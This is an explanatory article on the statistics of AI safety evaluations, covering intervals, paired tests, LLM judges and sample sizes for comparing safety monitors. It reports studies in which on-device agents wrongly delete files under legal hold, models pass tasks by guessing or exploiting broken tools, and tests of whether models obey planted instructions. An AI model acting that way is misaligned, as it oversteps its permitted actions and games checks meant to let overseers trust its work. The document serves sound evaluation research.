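Otterson's first experiment originally produced a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, far below 0.0625, from 217 discordant pairs that all favoured the GPT critic. The software had cut off Claude's longer replies at 16,000 tokens and then rejected them as faulty. It set no such limit for GPT, whose replies were much shorter. Automatic checks missed the problem, and a reviewer noticed it only after all the runs had finished. More runs with the same limit would have made the p-value even smaller.

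## OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a few hundred prompts

Public safety benchmarks commonly contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, several times as many cases as most pilots of safety tools. That is enough to tell a good system from a bad one, but it may not show which of two systems is better when both get about nine in ten prompts right. A comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, illustrates this. Newer models have replaced them, but the same arithmetic applies to any two systems that rarely fail.

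### Ten more correct answers out of 250

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to train models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. OpenAI reported that o1, trained this way, was a "Pareto improvement" on rivals including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, meaning it gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. The main chart used two public benchmarks. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful requests, which evaluators combine with known jailbreaks.

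Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, estimated the number of correct answers by counting pixels on the chart. They then used a z-test, which divides the difference between two rates by the standard error it would have if the true rates were equal:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[2p(1 − p)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, p is their average and n is the number of prompts given to each model. For XSTest, z is 0.040/0.0259, or 1.55, which gives a p-value of 0.12. The table adds 95% intervals for the differences.

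| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Difference in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 4.0 (−1.1 to 9.1) | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 8.6 (2.8 to 14.4) | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT, human ratings | 92% | 90% | 2.0 (−2.5 to 6.5) | 0.38 |

The Pareto improvement OpenAI described requires an advantage on both benchmarks, but the XSTest result is too uncertain to establish one. Beyer and colleagues stress that OpenAI's overall findings remain sound, but only because the company also tested on larger internal datasets.

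The XSTest result isn't evidence that the models are equally good either. If their true rates were 92.8% and 88.8%, only about a third of comparisons with 250 prompts per model would reach significance, and 80% power would require about 820 prompts per model. Three more correct answers for o1 would have lowered the p-value to 0.04, and a count estimated from pixels could be off by one or two answers.

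The error bars on OpenAI's chart could mislead a reader because they show one standard deviation, about half the width of a 95% interval. Such bars, calculated with the binomial formula, would run from 91.2% to 94.4% for o1 on XSTest and from 86.8% to 90.8% for Claude, so they wouldn't overlap even though the p-value is 0.12.

The z-test also assumes the two sets of answers are independent, although both models received the same prompts. A paired test uses the discordant pairs, meaning the prompts on which only one model succeeded, and their number can't be calculated from the totals. If Claude failed on all 18 of the prompts that o1 got wrong, there were ten discordant pairs, all in o1's favour, and p = 0.002. If Claude got all 18 right, there were 46 discordant pairs, split 28 to 18 in o1's favour, and p = 0.18. The paired result is significant only if Claude got at most five of those 18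 right. Outsiders who have only a chart can't check this, though OpenAI could from its records.

Chance variation between runs adds to the disagreements. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts. If o1 varied as much, a single run would misclassify about 19 of XSTest's 250 prompts, nearly twice the gap between the two models.

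### A gap that mostly came from the judge

The StrongREJECT result looks much stronger, with a p-value of 0.004, but it depends on a language model's ratings of which answers were safe. In an appendix to OpenAI's paper, human raters judged 92% of o1's answers and 90% of Claude's to be safe. The automated ratings were lower by 4.5 percentage points for o1 and 11.1 for Claude, so most of the 8.6-point gap came from the language model underrating Claude more than o1.

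The StrongREJECT counts are also only approximate equivalents. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025) explains that the company scores each prompt by the model's safety against the most effective tenth of jailbreaks, so a prompt can earn a fraction of a point. Fractional scores vary less than zeros and ones with the same average, so the z-test probably overstates the sampling error. A smaller error would make the judge's result even more significant, but it wouldn't correct any bias in the judge.

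Other evidence suggests that this problem is common. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on 5.3 million answers and found that the gap between their verdicts varied by up to 24 percentage points from model to model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance in many settings. Its sample contained only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, most of them wrongly, so it was much harder to judge than an ordinary mix.

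Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises researchers never to run significance tests directly on a judge's scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. The recommended alternative is to have people rate a random subset of the answers, and then use the judge's average error on that subset to correct its average on the full set. In its simplest form:

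corrected rate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human rating − judge's rating) on the subset

For Claude, this correction would add about 11 points to 78.9%. With 50 human-rated answers, its standard error is at least 4.4 points, more than twice the 2-point gap that people found between the models. A small set of human labels can be enough to show that a judge is biased but too small to rank two good models.

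### Why 30 out of 30 needs a different interval

The usual confidence interval for a success rate comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal distribution. If a tool succeeds on k of n cases, and p̂ = k/n, the 95% interval is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n]

This formula estimates the spread from the observed rate, and the estimate is very inaccurate when that rate is near 0% or 100%. If a monitor catches 30 of 30 planted violations, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it catches 29 of 30, the interval runs from 90% to an impossible 103%.

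Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, set out three alternatives for a single success rate. The Wilson interval uses the spread that each candidate value of the true rate would produce, instead of the spread at the observed rate. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

{p̂ + z²/2n ± z√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²]} / (1 + z²/n)

For a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 30/33.84, or 89%.

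The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. For k observed successes, the lower limit is the rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. For 30 out of 30, the lower limit L satisfies L³⁰ = 0.025, so L is about 88%. The upper limit is 100%, the highest possible rate.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each possible rate was before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, the distribution after the test is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval covers its middle 95%. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the prior is right.

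| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% | 88% to 100% | 89% to 99.9% |
| 29 of 30 | 90% to 103% | 83% to 99% | 83% to 99.9% | 83% to 99% |
| 232 of 250 | 90% to 96% | 89% to 95% | 89% to 96% | 89% to 95% |

The last row is o1's XSTest score. At that sample size the four methods nearly agree, so a better formula would not have fixed the comparison with Claude. The choice of method matters most for a pilot with a few dozen cases and a near-perfect score.

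### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues checked the methods on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100% and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller sets. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every size. Bowyer and colleagues prefer these two to the exact interval, which is reliable but wider than necessary.

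Averaging over all possible rates understates the problem for a very good tool. If a monitor's true catch rate is 97% and its developer tests it on 30 violations, it will catch all 30 about 40% of the time, and the usual 95% interval will then exclude the true rate. Overall, the usual interval contains the true rate in only 60% of such studies, compared with 94% for the Wilson interval and 99% for the exact interval.

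Wilson intervals can also contain the true rate less often than stated. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), their coverage fell as low as 89%, for 11 cases and a true rate of 95%. With three runs and the same true rate, coverage is only 86%, because the interval contains the true rate only if all three runs succeed. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which recommends Wilson intervals for computer-using agents, is therefore too optimistic when it describes their coverage as near the stated level even with three runs and extreme rates.

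The bootstrap also gives a zero-width interval, because every resample of 30 successes contains 30 successes. Arawjo warns against using it on small evaluations, as do Bowyer and colleagues. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that its bootstrap intervals can be too narrow for very small datasets and for success rates near 0% or 100%.

To compare two systems, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing many pairs of plausible true rates from the two Bayesian distributions and counting how often one system has the higher rate. Applied to the XSTest totals with uniform priors, this gives a probability of about 94% that o1's true rate is higher than Claude's. The probability that o1 is better on both benchmarks is about 93% with the automated judge's scores and about 75% with the human ratings. These figures ignore the pairing of prompts, but they are a better description of the evidence than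 "not significant". The public results make OpenAI's claim more likely than not, but they are far from settling it.

Paired comparisons and clustered questions need their own statistical models. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, only a Bayesian method that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. They also offer a Bayesian method for paired comparisons, but Arawjo found that it performs worse beyond about 125 cases.

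### Eight test suites and a 1% harm rate

Safety evaluators often want to compare models on harms much rarer than the failures on XSTest. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how reliably eight widely used test suites could detect that a new model had halved a 1% harm rate. Statistical power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%, so even the largest suite would miss the improvement about four times in ten.

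The table gives results for four of the suites. The last column shows the highest harm rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding no harmful answers in the test.

| Suite | Prompts | Harmful answers expected at 1% and at 0.5% | Power | Upper limit after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 2.5 and 1.25 | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 4 and 2 | 18.7% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 5.2 and 2.6 | 22.6% | 0.57% |
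| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 21 and 10.5 | 59.3% | 0.14% |

The power figures match those of a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would lower the range to roughly 9% to 47%. The normal approximation also overstates power when so few harmful answers are expected. With 250 prompts per model, the old model must give at least five harmful answers, even if the new one gives none, for a one-sided Fisher's exact test to show a significant improvement. The test would detect the improvement only about 4% of the time.

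Kaur calculates that 80% power would take 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. The sample-size formula used earlier for a monitor that improves from 70% to 80% explains why. When harm is rare, the variance of each result is close to the harm rate itself. Halving a rate of h then requires:

n per model ≈ 7.85 × (h + h/2) / (h/2)² ≈ 47/h

The old model therefore has to give about 47 harmful answers, whatever the harm rate, before a test is likely to detect that the new model has halved that rate. That takes about 4,700 prompts at a rate of 1% and 47,000 at 0.1%. Testing both models on the same prompts can lower these numbers if the models tend to fail on the same ones.

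Kaur says these sample-size calculations don't rank the suites by quality. The harm rates are assumptions, and not every suite measures harm. XSTest measures refusals of harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites have enough prompts to detect a drop to 4%.

Beyer and colleagues want larger benchmarks but also make the case for small ones. Some attacks take hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so requiring thousands of prompts would exclude many academic researchers. Small sets are also enough to detect large effects. They cite work that used only 50 prompts to show that attacks tailored to a particular model can succeed very often.

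### What a clean result can rule out

Kaur mainly argues that critics go too far when they dismiss safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. Showing that one model is safer than another is harder than showing that a single model's harm rate is below some limit. A suite that is much too small to compare two models can still be large enough to show that one model's harm rate is below the limit.

If a model's true harm rate is h, the probability that it gives no harmful answers to n independent prompts is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for h gives the upper limit in the table, which is about 3/n, hence the name "rule of three". At a harm rate of 1%, the 520 prompts of AdvBench would all produce harmless answers only 0.5% of the time, so a result with no harmful answers is strong evidence that the rate is below 1%. It takes 299 prompts to bring that probability below 5%, and seven of the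 eight suites have at least that many.

The same clean result is very weak evidence about rarer harms. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would do so 95% of the time. Reducing the chance of a clean result below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts for the first model and 30,000 for the second. Kaur concludes that for a harm that would be catastrophic even once in 100,000 answers, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

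The amount of evidence needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to have a given harm rate or half that rate, and who considers releasing the worse model 100 times as bad as delaying unnecessarily. To justify release, a test with no harmful responses must be at least 100 times as likely under the lower rate. This requires 915 prompts if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

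All these numbers depend on the prompts being independent. Kaur notes that many benchmark prompts are variations on the same templates, and even an intraclass correlation of 0.1 in groups of 25 gives a design effect of 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit after a clean result would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

It also matters whether the rate counts prompts or answers. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact confidence interval for that share is 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. That number is needed to describe the risk to users, because a user receives one answer at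 a time.

Several clean answers to a prompt are weak evidence that it is safe. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two models on 5,694 prompts, first with five answers per prompt and then with 150. One model had no failures on 4,923 prompts in the first round, but 790 of those produced at least one failure in the second. The other model had no failures on 5,610 prompts in the first round, and 214 of those produced at least one in the second. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate, which barely changed between rounds, but not to identify which prompts could cause a failure.

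A limit on the harm rate also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

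## What a credible comparison of two tools needs

In the earlier example, a company's monitor catches 70% of violations and a developer's new monitor really catches 80%. To convince the company, the developer needs enough cases to show a 10-point gain. She also needs controls, so that the gain can't come from the way someone wrote, labeled or scored the cases.

### Checking what the planted violations do

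Developers can use planted violations to build a tool and still keep them out of the final test, as Mohl and colleagues did with their transcript scanners. In some of the runs that produced their planted transcripts, the model had the correct answer available but often ignored it and attempted the task honestly, which left little or nothing for a scanner to find. In other runs, the team told the model to announce that it had the answer. The scanners flagged nearly all of the resulting transcripts, but the team considered them much less realistic.

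In the final test, a scanner running on GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the natural cases in which a model could pass by guessing (95% interval 80% to 100%), but only 25% of those with an ambiguous answer format (13% to 51%). Reviewers confirmed 20 violations of the ambiguous-format type, and the scanner had flagged 14 of them. That raw rate of 70% is too high because reviewers read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones. To get the 25% figure, the team weighted each reviewed transcript by the number it represented, a correction that is easy to forget. For example, if reviewers read 25 of 200 unflagged transcripts, each violation they find there counts as eight.

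A test also needs runs in which nothing is wrong. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults in simulated robots, such as making one arm release an object before the other is ready to take it. They ran 1,600 simulations with a fault. For each one, they added a control run, in which the same procedure changed nothing, and an exact repeat with the same settings and random seeds. Their safety checks raised no false alarms in the control runs, which shows that the planting procedure doesn't set off the checks by itself. All the repeats matched the originals, which shows that the software is reproducible but adds no information about other tasks.

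The team also checked whether each fault took effect and whether the robot then met the hazard the fault was supposed to create. The robot met the hazard in 1,230 of the 1,600 runs and broke a safety rule in 699. The other 901 runs contained no violation, so a test that counted every planted fault as a violation would understate the detection rate of a monitor that raised no alarm in those runs.

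### Changing one thing at a time

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. In one kind of test, the small model received a queue of ten requests to delete files, and the seventh file was under a legal hold that forbade deletion. Each queue had two versions that differed only in the third file, which was an ordinary file in one version and a file whose legal hold had ended in the other.

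Models that had the second kind of file in their queue were more likely to wrongly delete the seventh file. For the most affected model, Nemotron-3.5, violations rose from 84 to 813 in 1,536 runs of each version. Since the versions were otherwise identical, the third file must have caused the difference. DeVilling's ChatGPT sessions couldn't isolate a cause in this way.

A comparison of two monitors should give both the same records, the same information about each record, and the same limits on time and length. Otterson's first experiment accidentally broke this rule when the software cut off only one critic's replies.

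Before collecting data, the on-device team fixed the design and analysis of each confirmatory test in a time-stamped entry in its code records, so it couldn't pick a favourable analysis afterwards. It also counted every run, including those in which the model had not deleted the third file. Dropping those runs would have left only runs in which the model was more inclined to delete files in general, and the two versions would no longer have been comparable.

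The team ran models at up to three settings for how randomly they pick words, and its main table shows each model at the setting with the largest effect. This choice still favours large effects, so the repeats on new queues are a fairer guide. For Qwen3.5-9B, violations rose by 23 percentage points in the main table and 16 on new queues. For Nemotron-3.5, they rose by 47 points at first and 52 on new queues.

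### Independent authors and blind labels

Someone other than the tool's developer should write the test cases, and the people who label them should not know what the tool decided. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes a planned pilot with both precautions. It will test an AI agent that helps a bank check the statistical models behind its lending decisions. Independent authors will write 12 families of cases and keep them private. Two experts will score the results without knowing whether the agent was involved and without seeing each other's scores. A missing or invalid answer will count as a miss, because otherwise an agent could improve its score by crashing on the hardest cases.

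Few studies manage all of this. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, the people labeling the data could see the scanners' output. This may have helped them notice violations they would have overlooked, but it may also have biased their labels towards the scanners' results. In the on-device study, two language models checked which requests were forbidden, and one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, was also being tested. The team acknowledges that no human annotators checked these labels. It avoided one source of error by having a program count the violations, which only required checking whether a deletion command named the forbidden file.

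### A trivial rule and a strong rival

A credible comparison should include a trivial rule, to check whether the test is too easy, and a strong alternative, to check whether the new tool adds anything to what its users already have. The category rule served the first purpose for Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor. For Ahmadi Achachlouei, the strong alternative is the set of automated tests a bank could run without AI.

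Ahmadi Achachlouei built six artificial cases with five planted faults, three of which the automated tests report, and then ran four simple scripts in place of the agent. The first repeated the automated tests' findings, and the second did the same but also requested further investigation of every case. The third treated harmless differences as defects, and the fourth treated everything the model's developer had written as true. All four scripts got four of the six cases right and found three of the five faults, but none found either of the two that the automated tests miss.

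The scripts also differed on the harmless material. The third script raised false alarms on 9 of 14 harmless differences, and the second made 12 unnecessary requests. The test used no real AI agent, so these results show only that the scoring method can distinguish known kinds of bad behaviour. A comparison of the monitors should count the violations that only the new monitor catches and those that only the current one catches.

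A strong baseline can also show what a complicated method is good for. Tian and colleagues compared *EAST*'s way of generating tests with a simple rule that always picks the first suitable fault. The two methods exposed robots to the intended hazard about equally often, with *EAST* ahead by 2.0 percentage points (95% interval −0.2 to 4.4). But the share of tests that triggered safety violations was 6.7 points higher for the simple rule (2.9 to 11.1). The team claims that *EAST*'s main advantage is breadth. In each repetition it targeted all 74 possible combinations of task, robot controller and fault, and it obtained valid evidence for 63 of them.

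### How many violations the comparison takes

If the company tries each monitor on its own set of violations, it needs about 291 per monitor, or 582 in all, for 80% power to detect the gain from 70% to 80%. Running both monitors on the same violations takes far fewer, because a violation that both catch or both miss says nothing about which monitor is better. McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs:

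z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of violations that only the new monitor catches, and c is the number that only the current one catches. The difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

To plan the study, let g be the true gap between the detection rates and q the share of violations on which the monitors disagree. Each violation scores +1 if only the new monitor catches it, −1 if only the current one does and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is g and their variance is q − g². If there were no gap, the variance would be q. The observed gap must exceed 1.96√(q/n) to be significant, and it will do so in 80% of studies if the true gap is larger than that limit by 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

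n = [1.96√q + 0.84√(q − g²)]² / g²

Suppose the monitors disagree on 26% of violations. For a 10-point gap, the new monitor must be the only one to catch 18% of violations and the current monitor the only one to catch 8%. The formula gives:

n = [1.96 × 0.510 + 0.84 × 0.5]² / 0.01 = about 202

With 202 violations, we expect roughly 36 discordant pairs to favour the new monitor and 16 to favour the other, which gives a z of 2.8 and a p-value of 0.006. The result is significant if those 52 pairs split at least 34 to 18.

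| Share of violations on which the tools disagree | Violations needed for a 10-point gap | Violations needed for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77 | 312 |
| 15% | 116 | 469 |
| 20% | 155 | 626 |
| 25% | 194 | 783 |
| 30% | 234 | 940 |

Halving the gap between two monitors roughly quadruples the number of violations needed to detect it. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 783 violations if the monitors disagree on 25% of them, so a few hundred cases are rarely enough to rank two good monitors.

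The disagreement rate is the hardest number to estimate. If the monitors' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 38% of violations, and the study would need 296 violations. A pilot can provide only a rough estimate. If the monitors disagreed on 8 of 30 pilot violations, the exact 95% interval for the disagreement rate would be 12% to 46%, and the study could need anywhere from about 94 to 358 violations. Planning for unrelated errors is a sensible precaution when the pilot is that small.

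The formula also assumes that each monitor gives one verdict per violation and that the violations are independent, so it doesn't allow for groups of similar variants. If the developer wrote five variants of each scenario and the intraclass correlation of the score differences were 0.3, the design effect would be 2.2 and she would need about 445 violations instead of 202.

For fewer than 100 cases, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. With five discordant pairs that all favour one tool, this gives p = 0.031 instead of 0.0625. Otterson's first experiment had this split, so the choice of test would have changed whether the result was significant, which is a good reason to choose the test in advance.

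Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval for estimating the size of the gap. It adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the total before applying the usual formula for paired data. With discordant counts of 36 and 16 among 202 violations, the interval runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points. A study with 80% power can therefore show that the new monitor is better without showing whether the gain is large enough to justify switching.

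### Harmless cases that resemble violations

These calculations don't account for false alarms. For a fair comparison, the developer should first adjust both monitors on a separate set of harmless cases until they flag about the same share of those cases. She can then compare their detection rates on the violations and check their false-alarm rates on new harmless cases.

The harmless cases should look like violations. In the on-device study, for example, a file with an expired legal hold is marked like a forbidden file, but deleting it is correct. A monitor that reacts to the words "legal hold" would flag both. When Tian and colleagues trained models to avoid the violations, they also checked that the models still deleted such files.

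The upper limit that Kaur calculated for harm rates after a clean result can also be calculated for false alarms. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 299 independent harmless cases, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 1% with 95% confidence. With 30 cases, the limit is 9.5%. Reaching a 1% limit takes 473 cases if one false alarm occurs and 628 if two occur. The developer should fix the number of cases beforehand, and 299 is usually too few, because a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% would get through them without a false alarm only about 22% of the time.

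Ahmadi Achachlouei stresses that variants of one case don't count separately, and that 12 independent families with no failures still allow a failure rate of about 22%. The same arithmetic applies to *EAST*, which had no false alarms in 1,600 control runs. If those runs were independent, the upper limit on the false alarm rate would be about 0.2%. But they came from only 12 combinations of task and robot controller. If all the runs of a combination gave the same result, the limit would be 22%. The right limit is probably somewhere between, since each run also had its own fault and starting conditions.

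### Precision when violations are rare

As the example of the 30-case pilot showed, precision falls when violations are rare. If b is the share of cases that are violations, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = bD / [bD + (1 − b)F]

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of violations and flags 5% of harmless cases. In a test with equal numbers of both, 95% of its flags are correct. If one case in 1,000 is a violation, only about 2% of its flags are correct, because among 100,000 cases it catches 95 of the 100 violations but also flags 4,995 harmless cases.

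| Share of cases that are violations | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 49% |

For example, Mohl and colleagues' GPT-5.4 scanner for broken tools caught 74% of the transcripts with this fault and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. Only 16% of its flags were correct, which implies that roughly 3% of the transcripts had the fault.

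Low base rates can also reverse the choice between two monitors. Suppose one catches 80% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and another catches 70% with a rate of 1%. Among 100,000 actions that include 100 violations, the first catches ten more but raises about 4,000 more false alarms. A company whose staff must investigate every flag might well prefer the second.

If one case in 1,000 is a violation, the false-alarm rate has to be around 0.1% for about half of all flags to be correct. Demonstrating a rate that low takes about 3,000 independent harmless cases with no false alarms. Companies can often get that many from ordinary logs if someone checks whether the flagged records are harmless.

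### More sources or more cases from each source

Once the developer knows how many cases she needs, she has to decide how many different sources they should come from, such as scenarios, customers, software projects or authors. For Qiu's 100 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates to 3.9 with 50 and 6.6 with 20. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, so the usual output would not have shown the loss of precision.

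Sources matter much less when the cases within them vary a lot. Qiu also analysed SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks from 12 software projects. Differences between projects accounted for only about 3% of the variance in results, compared with about three quarters for differences between the mathematics templates. Forty tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole set.

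Survey statisticians have a formula for balancing the two. If setting up a new source costs k times as much as adding another case from it, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the most efficient plan is:

cases per source = √[k(1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a new scenario costs ten times as much as another variant of an existing one, the best number of variants per scenario is about two for the mathematics problems (ρ = 0.74) and about 17 for the programming tasks (ρ = 0.034). More variants than that would be a poor use of the budget, even if a language model can write them cheaply.

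The on-device study shows how misleading a count of runs can be. Gemma-4-E4B broke the rule 58 times in 1,536 runs with the unusual third file and never in 1,536 runs with the ordinary one. Fisher's exact test on the runs would give a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The team's test treated each of the 48 queues as one unit and gave p = 0.058, which implies that the violations came from only about five queues. Repeats of the experiment gave p-values from 0.0001 to 0.034, so the effect seems real, but the first experiment was far weaker evidence for it than a test on the runs would suggest.

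A developer with only a few sources can't fix this with a better analysis of the same data. Qiu resampled whole projects to widen the intervals, but the resulting 95% intervals contained the right value 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because one project's data can't be used to estimate how much projects differ. Estimates from earlier results worked much better. When the tasks came from at least two projects, ten earlier systems' results on the same tasks were enough to predict, within 3%, how much the standard deviation would typically grow for 119 other systems. Results from three systems predicted this nearly as well.

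### Allowing for errors by automated judges

A developer who plants the violations knows the right answers. She may use a language model as a judge when the violations are natural, or when someone has to decide whether a monitor's explanation makes sense. The judge's mistakes distort the comparison most when they affect one tool more than the other, as they did with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Suppose two monitors each explain a violation correctly 80% of the time. The judge rejects every incorrect explanation, but it also rejects 5% of the first monitor's correct explanations and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more briefly. The monitors then score 76% and 68%. With 1,000 explanations from each, this gap has a p-value of about 0.00006 even though the judge's errors produced all of it, and adding more cases would only lower the p-value. The judge would still agree with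 people on 92% of the explanations, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, which researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement.

Arawjo found the same problem in simulations. With yes-or-no scores, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to false positives about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

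Biased judges can also hide real gains. In one of Arawjo's examples, also simulated, a judge preferred long answers, and a new version of a program wrote better but shorter ones. The judge scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. After a correction based on 15 human ratings per version, the new version was 1.43 points ahead (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true gain of 1.5.

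The correction works only if the human-rated subset is a random sample of the cases. In a paired comparison, people must rate both tools on the same cases. The developer must also tune the judge's instructions using other data, because a judge tuned on the subset will make fewer errors there than elsewhere. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per tool.

The judge's scores then increase the value of the human ratings by a limited amount. If people rate h of N cases, and r is the correlation between the human and the automated scores, the result is about as precise as one from this many human ratings:

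effective number = h / [1 − r²(1 − h/N)]

For a paired comparison, r is the correlation between the differences people find between the two tools and the differences the judge finds. With 50 human ratings, 1,000 cases scored by the judge and an r² of 0.4, the effective number of human ratings is 81, and scoring more cases could never raise it above 83. If a comparison would need 202 human-rated violations without a judge, having a judge score 1,000 could reduce that number to about 132 with an r² of 0.4, or about 92 with an r² of 0.6. Arawjo considers a judge with an r² below 0.2 not worth using.

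It also helps to compare a judge with a baseline that gives the same answer every time. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) used a language model as a judge to label the safety risk in 54 answers from other models and from itself. The judge matched Reynolds's own labels 72% of the time, but always choosing the most common label would have matched 80%. The judge correctly labeled none of the 11 answers that Reynolds marked as risky. A simple program that searched for forbidden words gave high priority to all seven answers that broke the rules, along with four others. The judge recognized only three of the seven.

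### What a pilot may claim

Reynolds's pilot study uses 18 short tests of whether models can tell real instructions from quoted or planted ones. Three small models took each test once. Reynolds wrote the tests, decided the right answers and labeled the results, and says so. Reynolds claims that the procedure runs from start to finish and exposes faults in the tests and the judge. Reynolds also states that the pilot doesn't establish differences in safety between leading models and can't be used to certify a system for release.

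One of the faults was an ambiguous test, which gave the models two instructions and then referred to "the previous instruction". The models were expected to point out the ambiguity, but two followed one instruction and the third followed the other. Reynolds doubts that the expected response is the only defensible one but left it unchanged, because revising the answer key after seeing the results could bias the scores. People who have not seen the models' answers will review it later.

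Reynolds also interprets the pilot's most striking result cautiously. Hiding the expected answers from one judge lowered its agreement with Reynolds's labels on rule-breaking by 16.7 percentage points. That was the largest of three such effects, all estimated from 18 tests. Combining the three in one statistical model reduced the estimate to 9.7 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 25.7, and Reynolds concludes that the data don't give a precise estimate of the effect for any single judge.

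For the next study, Reynolds had planned to count an effect as a success only if the lower end of its interval was above 20 points. Reynolds dropped that rule before collecting any data, because estimates that pass such a threshold are too large on average. Reynolds now uses the 20-point figure only to decide how many tests the study needs.

Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet run the banking pilot but has set out what would count as failure. The pilot will produce 24 outputs, two from each of the 12 families of cases. The design fails if fewer than 20 outputs are complete, if the experts can't score more than 90% of the material independently, if their agreement (kappa) is below 0.60, or if checking an output typically takes more than 30 minutes. A pilot of this size can test these criteria, but according to the paper, it can't establish a 1% safety rate or show that the agent is worth its cost.

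Preliminary work can also find faults in the evaluation itself. Earlier versions of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test software had nine defects but passed all of their own checks. In one version, the program that compared two results never ran the software it was meant to test, so every comparison passed. Ahmadi Achachlouei then built 16 deliberately broken versions of the evaluation to confirm that the current checks reject them. Three passed until new checks were added.

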